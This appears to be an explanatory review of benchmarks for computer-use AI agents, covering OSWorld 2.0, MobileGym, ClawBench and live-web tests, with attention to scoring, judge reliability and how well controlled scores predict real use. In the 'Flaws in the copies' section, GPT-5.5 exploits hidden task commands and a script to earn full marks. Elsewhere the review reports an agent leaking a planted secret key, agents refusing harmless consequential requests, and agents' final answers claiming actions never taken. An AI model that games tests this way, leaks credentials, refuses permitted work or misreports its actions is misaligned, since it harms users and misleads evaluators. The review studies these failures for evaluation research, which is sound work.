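About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who learned the software and drew on online discussions, tutorials and their own work. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to include unrealistic documents, combine unrelated steps and allow cheating. ScaleWoB avoided part of this problem by starting from people's actual requests.

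In ten tasks, the situation can change while the agent is working. In one, the agent has to fill in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules in TeamChat. During the task, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that dismissed the notifications about these changes would fill in the form incorrectly.

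The timing of injected messages affects how fair the test is. A message sent ten minutes into a task might reach a slow agent before it has filled in the affected row and a fast agent afterwards, so only the fast agent would have to go back and correct its work.

Six tasks test whether the agent asks for help when it should. An AI model plays the user and can answer only from facts in the task's setup. In one task, the agent is completing an application for a US student visa document and finds a bank certificate for $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should stop and ask for better evidence instead of submitting an application that the authorities will reject.

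### An expense claim from start to finish

In another task, the user has been to the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the costs. The instruction mentions the emails, the bank account, a guide to the rules and an earlier claim, but leaves the agent to work out what it needs from each. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent used 493 steps:

1. It read the guide in LibreOffice Writer, which gives a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
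2. It found the receipts in MailHub. One, for an Airbnb stay, lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to choose the right figure.
3. It opened the earlier claim in ExpenseFlow to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. It filtered the payments in VaultBank by travel and matched two flights and two Airbnb stays to the receipts.
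5. It wrote a short program to produce three Word documents with screenshots as evidence.
6. It entered five expenses in ExpenseFlow, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The task can also include a new email that changes the claim, and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user. The agent submitted the claim, but made mistakes in the location for the daily allowance and left out some of the images. It scored 0.76. An employer might well send such a claim back, and OSWorld 2.0 counts it as a failure when reporting how many tasks an agent fully completed.

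### Checkpoints and scores

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, which the evaluator applies to the final state in any order. The partial score is the share of available points the agent earns, and full completion requires all of them. The table shows results at release with a 500-step limit. The first three models could take several actions per step, and the other two took one.

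| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so the longer tasks revealed a weakness that the older ones no longer did. Newer models have since done better on the longer tasks. Claude Opus 5, for example, fully completed 31.4% of them, according to Steel's leaderboard.

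Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 earned almost the same partial score, but Opus finished more tasks. On tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%, but neither completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which should take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Yuan and colleagues found that agents usually handled individual clicks and programs well, but lost track of requirements, overlooked new messages and failed to check their work.

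Such long tasks make precise measurement expensive. Running all 108 tasks once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, or $72.40 per task. With so few tasks, the simple 95% margin of error on the model's completion rate is 7.6 percentage points, so its 2.4-point lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

OSWorld 2.0 also checks some tasks for side effects, such as damaged documents or leaked passwords. In one task, the agent has to finish a machine learning project and upload the code to GitLab. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks but also uploaded a fake secret key that the developers had planted in the code. The evaluator could find the key because it had access to the GitLab server. Yuan and colleagues report these checks separately, so the leak didn't lower the score.

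### Flaws in the copies

A replica contains only what its builders chose to copy, and an agent may need something they left out. In a video-editing task in OSWorld 2.0, the agent looked on StreamView, the benchmark's replica of YouTube, for a tutorial. It got the message "Video not found" and had to continue without one.

Replicas can also contain things that the originals don't. In a hotel booking task, a moving advert blocks the page and has usually moved again by the time the agent clicks its close button. GPT-5.5 read the website's code instead, and found hidden commands for opening the hotel and checkout pages, with "task052" in their addresses. It used them to reach the checkout page and earned full marks. A real booking site also has hidden commands, but none written for a benchmark task. GPT-5.5 did something similar in a replica of Chrome's dinosaur game, where it inserted a script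 that watched the screen and pressed the keys.

These shortcuts matter because Yuan and colleagues designed both tasks to test whether agents can respond to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 fully completed three of the six tasks of this type, but its successes on these two are little evidence of that ability.

The student visa task has a subtler flaw. After the agent asked for better evidence, the simulated user supplied a new bank certificate. The agent questioned this one too, because the file was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one. Yuan and colleagues rightly present the second question as good judgement, but the hidden folder was probably a by-product of how the benchmark delivers files, and a real user would be less likely to raise that suspicion.

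Even a perfect copy becomes outdated, because the real service keeps changing. A 2026 replica of Uber Eats will have the same menus in 2028 unless someone updates it, and every update changes the test. OSWorld 2.0 handles this with numbered releases, much as Dong and colleagues recommend. Each release locks the versions of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machine. Corrections go into a new release, and testers should compare scores only within the same release.

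### When an AI model judges the result

OSWorld 2.0 has an AI model answer specific yes-or-no questions for checkpoints that code can't easily assess, such as whether an email suits its context. These answers account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models as judges by comparing their decisions with those of people on 20 tasks. The models agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. People also reviewed the answers of four models tested as simulated users. They found that three, including Sonnet 4.6, gave reasonable answers every time, and the fourth did so 95.8% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 for both roles.

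Small judge error rates matter more for full completion than for partial scores, because one wrong rejection lowers a partial score by a few points but turns a completed task into a failure. Suppose a task has four checkpoints that need a judge, and the judge's errors are independent. A judge that is right 98.5% of the time will get all four right in 94% of runs (0.985⁴), while one that is right 93% of the time will do so in only 75%.

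Code-based checks can also be wrong. In one run of the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained the right certificate and submitted the application, but lost points because of how the evaluator handled equivalent formats. GPT-5.5 labeled reports of four models' runs, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs received a label for a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or scoring recorded. This label covers problems such as expired sessions and missing files as well as scoring errors, and doesn't establish that the verdict was wrong. Still, it suggests that many failures need a closer look.

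### One model in three roles

Testers can also replace the judge and the simulated user with other models, which makes scores harder to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a manager chooses the next part of the task, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result before the manager continues. With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the harness fully completed 8.3% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, compared with 2.8% in the official results for the same model. The partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%.

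Ma and colleagues also used Qwen 3.7-Plus as OSWorld 2.0's judge and simulated user, so the same model was agent, evaluator and user. The official results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user, and Yuan and colleagues had not validated Qwen for either role. A model may miss mistakes as the judge that it made as the agent. It may also follow the simulated user's answers unusually well because it wrote them.

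Shared errors probably don't explain the whole improvement, because code determines most of the score. But the number of fully completed tasks rose only from three to nine, and a lenient judge could have affected some of those six additional completions. The harness also let the agent run commands directly, while the official test gave it only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Rescoring the saved final states with Sonnet 4.6 would show how much the choice of judge mattered, though it wouldn't remove the effect of the simulated user's answers.

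Ma and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the tasks. It fully completed 12 with the harness and seven without it. With the harness, it completed eight tasks that it had not completed without it, but it failed to fully complete three that it had, scoring zero on two of them. The difference of 14.7 percentage points is smaller than the 18.5-point margin of error for paired results, so chance could explain it.

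## Do scores in controlled environments predict performance in real use?

Aggarwal and colleagues note that several developers report that their agents score higher than people on OSWorld-Verified. Few studies have checked whether such scores carry over to live apps and websites, and most of those that did also changed the tasks or the scoring.

### What a score could predict

A controlled score could predict an agent's success rate in real use, how it would rank against other agents, or which tasks it would fail. Suppose three agents score 90%, 70% and 50% in a controlled environment, and 60%, 40% and 20% in real use. The controlled scores predict the ranking correctly but overstate each agent's success rate by 30 percentage points. Another agent might score 70% in both settings but fail on long forms in the controlled environment and on login pages in real use. The controlled score would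 predict its success rate, but a developer who used the test to decide what to fix would work on long forms instead of login pages.

Agents' rankings stay the same in real use when real conditions make the tasks harder for every agent by about the same amount. They change when an obstacle affects some agents more than others, for example if one agent refuses to press "Pay" and another doesn't. They can also change by chance when the scores are close, as they are at the top of OSWorld-Verified.

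*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by their predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark's tasks and their ranks on tasks outside it. The proposal is untested. It also covers only ranking, so the benchmark in the example above would have perfect predictive validity even though it overstates every agent's success rate by 30 points.

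### The same tasks in a simulator and on a real phone

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, come closest to a direct test. Their browser-based simulator imitates 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in it, then compared the original and trained versions on 59 tasks, both in the simulator and on a Redmi phone with real apps.

| | Simulator | Real phone |
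|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% |

The success rates in the simulator and on the phone are close, and about 95% of the improvement from training carried over to the phone. However, the phone results come from one attempt per task, so the 72.9% success rate on the phone has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true difference from the simulator could be much larger than the measured one.

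The 59 tasks are also a selected group. Wu and colleagues started with 256 and set aside 189 that both versions had nearly always failed in the simulator. They dropped another eight because the phone couldn't reproduce the starting state or because the actions were irreversible. They tried 15 of the 189 on the phone, and neither version completed any, but with so few tasks, the true success rate on the 189 could still be as high as 20%.

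The simulator matched the phone less closely on individual tasks than on average. Wu and colleagues ran each task four times in the simulator and counted the runs whose outcome matched the one on the phone. By these counts, the trained model succeeded in 79% of its simulated runs on the 43 tasks it completed on the phone, and in about 70% on the 16 tasks it failed there. Its simulator results therefore did little to predict which tasks it would fail on the phone, partly because most of the selected tasks were ones it usually passed in the simulator. The difference was much larger for the original model, for which the figures were 58% and 23%.

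The trained model also took more steps in real apps, averaging 12.2 on the phone and 10.1 in the simulator when it completed a task that involved changing something. In one task, a Reddit community required a tag on each post, a rule the trained model had not encountered in training. The original model pressed the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps, while the trained model added the missing tag and finished.

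Comparing two versions of one model can't show whether different agents would rank the same way in simulated and real apps. The five agents in the ScaleWoB experiment described earlier did rank the same way in both, but the tasks were similar rather than identical. For AppSim-Bench, Feng and colleagues compared the replicas' appearance with that of the real apps, and mapped how the pages connect in one app and its replica. They didn't test agents in either comparison, and they say real-world studies are still needed.

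In *Fara-1.5* (2026), researchers built replicas of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, and trained a model on successful runs in them. The model then scored 83.4% overall on the live sites, higher than a control model trained on other websites. The replicas were realistic enough to teach useful skills, but the result doesn't show that a model would score the same on a replica as on the original site.

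### Live websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. People judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four completed around 30%. Developers had recently reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark.

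WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the drop can't be due to a move from controlled to live testing. Xue and colleagues traced much of it to WebVoyager's easier tasks and lenient scoring. A simple agent they built, which only searched Google and opened a result, completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main experiment, they also told agents not to use Google Search, which removed this shortcut.

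Scores on the same live benchmark can be hard to compare too. Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, with a top score of 42.3% for GPT-5. That is well below Operator's 61.3%, but the harness and the state of the websites differed, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5 was the worse model.

### Tasks that expire and sites that refuse

To build Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from a 2023 dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They also left out websites with strong bot protection, so their test is easier in that respect than the web agents face in real use. They plan to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable, but later agents will be tested on slightly different tasks.

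The choice of which tasks to remove can change a score by more than the gap between leading agents. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks but 69.2% on the 536 left after the agent's developers removed tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network. The developers also moved the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that inconsistent methods make it unclear whether published WebVoyager scores are reliable.

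Removing blocked tasks makes sense when measuring an agent's skill, but a user whose agent can't get past a bot check still has to book the hotel themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on a live site mix the agent's limits with the site's restrictions. The best solution is to report scores both with and without blocked tasks.

*RMSWeb* (2026) describes running all its models within the same period because scores can drift as websites change. This makes comparisons between those models fairer, but a developer testing a new agent six months later can't recreate the same conditions.

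### Stopping before the final click

Most live benchmarks have agents find information, because placing an order or submitting a job application would have real consequences. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such actions on live websites, with 153 tasks on 144 platforms that include purchases, bookings and applications. A person first completes each task and identifies the final request that the browser sends to the website. When an agent triggers the same request, the test software saves the request and blocks it before it reaches the site. An AI judge then compares the agent's run and saved request with the person's.

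This method can't show whether the agent would have handled a declined card or a sold-out room, because the website never answers the final request. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks that need a code sent to a phone, an identity check, or a payment they couldn't safely block.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the most of any of the eight models, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Bot checks stopped some runs, and some agents refused harmless requests because the actions had consequences. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page but didn't submit.

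Wu and colleagues saw no explicit refusals when agents made payments or deleted accounts in MobileGym's simulator. The two benchmarks used different tasks and harnesses, so this is only weak evidence that agents behave more cautiously on live sites. If they do, controlled tests will miss failures caused by that caution, even when they predict agents' other mistakes well.

### Live apps on physical phones

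*DigiData* (2025) uses human workers in place of most of the control that an emulator provides. Its benchmark, DigiData-Bench, includes written instructions for preparing each live app, such as creating an item that the agent must later delete. The workers follow these instructions, watch the agent, stop it before any unsafe action, and decide whether it succeeded. They stopped about 0.5% of runs, mostly because the agent was about to grant a permission without asking.

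This preparation made the results repeatable, at least in the short term. Scores from three evaluations of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The best agent completed 47.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.1% for human experts.

An automated version of DigiData-Bench covers only about half of the tasks. It leaves out those that need manual preparation, a login or location information, and those with a high risk of side effects. Running the benchmark without human workers therefore excludes some of the tasks that make live testing worthwhile. DigiData-Bench has no controlled copies of its apps, so it can't be used to measure how well scores in a simulator predict scores in the real apps.

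### How reliable are the judges?

Live tests usually depend on people or AI models to judge success. The table shows how often AI judges agreed with people.

| Test | AI judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o, WebVoyager's method | 73.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | o4-mini, Xue and colleagues' method | 85.7% |
| DigiData-Bench | GPT-4o | 89% |
| MobileGym tasks on a real phone | Qwen3.6-Plus | 89.8% |
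| ClawBench, runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.5% |
| ClawBench, runs by GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% |

WebVoyager's method did poorly partly because it relied on the agents' final answers, which sometimes described things the agents had not done. Xue and colleagues' method instead lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and checks them against the requirements.

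High agreement can be misleading when nearly every run fails. In ClawBench, the AI judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs (6.5%) and the human reviewer passed 13 (8.5%). They disagreed on 23 runs, the sum of 10 and 13. If the published percentages are correct, the two passed entirely different runs despite their similar success rates, and their 85% agreement consists only of runs they both marked as failures.

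An AI judge can also be adequate for choosing between agents but not for estimating how often one would succeed. On DigiData-Bench, GPT-4o's verdicts gave success rates 3 to 10 points higher than human verdicts did, but the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

Human judgments of success can also be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 apparently successful runs from a collection that people had already labelled, and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a phone.

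### Letting people set the tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, asked people to supply their own tasks. Each user chose Windows or Ubuntu, set up the desktop by opening apps or uploading files, and wrote a request. Two anonymous agents attempted it on identical cloud machines. The user then watched both recordings, judged whether each agent had succeeded, and picked the better one. The study kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

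The votes determine a strength β for each agent, and the probability that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB).

The published rating is 400 × log₁₀(e^β) + 1000. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1140. This 27-point lead means Claude Sonnet 4 would win about 54% of their direct comparisons, ignoring ties.

Users' preferences don't depend only on whether an agent succeeds. Users rated Operator higher than another agent, CoAct-1, although they judged that Operator succeeded less often (37.4% against 41.8%). CoAct-1 had few votes, so this reversal may be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues also found that users favoured agents that corrected their own mistakes and communicated well. Three annotators who independently labelled 100 runs agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for correctness and 0.72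 for preference (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals" compared with older benchmarks, but among the five agents in their comparison that also have OSWorld ranks, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 switch places. Four of these agents also have ranks on Online-Mind2Web, a live test. Of the six pairs these four form, Online-Mind2Web ranks two in the opposite order from users' preferences, and OSWorld ranks one. (The paper's comparison chart and leaderboard rank Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 in different orders. Using the chart adds one reversal to each count.) Four agents are too few to show that OSWorld predicts users' preferences better, but these results give no sign that the live test does.

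Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 rated higher on the OSWorld-like tasks, although the machines and the judging method were the same for both groups. A benchmark can therefore mis-rank agents if its tasks differ from those users bring, even if its software is completely realistic.

The arena still differs from everyday use. Most of the participants were paid, and people may invent different tasks for a study than they would delegate at work. The machines are also temporary and don't contain years of personal files. The arena also needs new votes to test each new agent.

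Simulating users with AI models costs less than hiring people but can distort the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on customer service tasks, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Such distortions could also affect scores on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in which the agent has to ask a simulated user for help.

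### Why a gap doesn't prove poor realism

Zhang and colleagues present the low scores on ClawBench as evidence of a large gap between controlled benchmarks and real websites. But ClawBench also differs from OSWorld in its harness, its way of judging success, and its tasks, which include more forms to fill in. Any of these differences could lower the scores.

Gaps of similar size appear when realism isn't the main difference. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate was about 63 percentage points lower on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, than on OSWorld-Verified, although both are mostly controlled environments. The drop from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web was also between two similar settings, since both are live benchmarks.

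Similar scores in a simulator and the real app don't prove that the simulator is realistic either. It might leave out both the adverts that make the real app harder to use and the search suggestions that make it easier. The effects of these omissions could cancel out for one agent but not for another.

### The experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the environment, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in a live app and its controlled copy. A sound version would work as follows:

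1. Choose the tasks before seeing any results, and include hard ones. Otherwise, the selection can hide differences, as it may have done in MobileGym.
2. Create live accounts with the same messages, orders and contacts as the copy.
3. Use several agents from different developers, with the same harness, settings and step limits in both versions.
4. Alternate between the live app and the copy over a few days, so that an update to the app or the model doesn't affect only one side.
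5. Block the final irreversible request in both versions, and have people judge both sets of runs by the same rules without knowing which is which, as far as possible.
6. Record runs that the live service blocked separately from other failures.

The researchers should also repeat the runs within each version, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time in the same environment. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task, two attempts will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Only a higher rate of disagreement between the versions would suggest that the copy differs from the original.

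Such an experiment would need about 510 tasks, each attempted once in each version, to measure an agent's average performance gap to within 5 percentage points. This assumes that a third of the tasks would have different outcomes in the two versions. MobileGym's 59 tasks were enough to rule out a collapse in performance on the real phone, but not a moderate drop.

### Combining many controlled runs with a few live ones

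Robotics researchers already make paired comparisons of this kind. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) surveys several. In one, eight robot control systems' scores in a simulator had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on a real-world leaderboard. In another, the correlation was 0.86, but the robots succeeded less often in the simulator than in the real world, so the simulator was more useful for comparing robots than for predicting their success rates.

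The survey also describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. The simplest calculation of this kind is

estimated live success = controlled success on all tasks + average of (live − controlled) on the paired tasks.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 1,000 controlled tasks, and on 50 tasks run in both settings, its success rate is 16 points lower live. Subtracting that gap gives an estimated live success rate of 64%. This corrects for a controlled environment that is easier than the live one, without requiring 1,000 live runs.

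The correction helps only if the copy predicts individual outcomes. When live and controlled results vary by similar amounts, the correlation between them must be above 0.5 for this simple formula to be more precise than the live runs alone. SureSim's developers likewise found that extra simulated runs didn't improve precision when the correlation was low. In Wu and colleagues' 59 tasks, the correlation between single runs was about 0.35 for the original model and 0.09 for the trained one. It would probably be higher across all 256 tasks, because the model seems to fail most of the other 197 in both settings.
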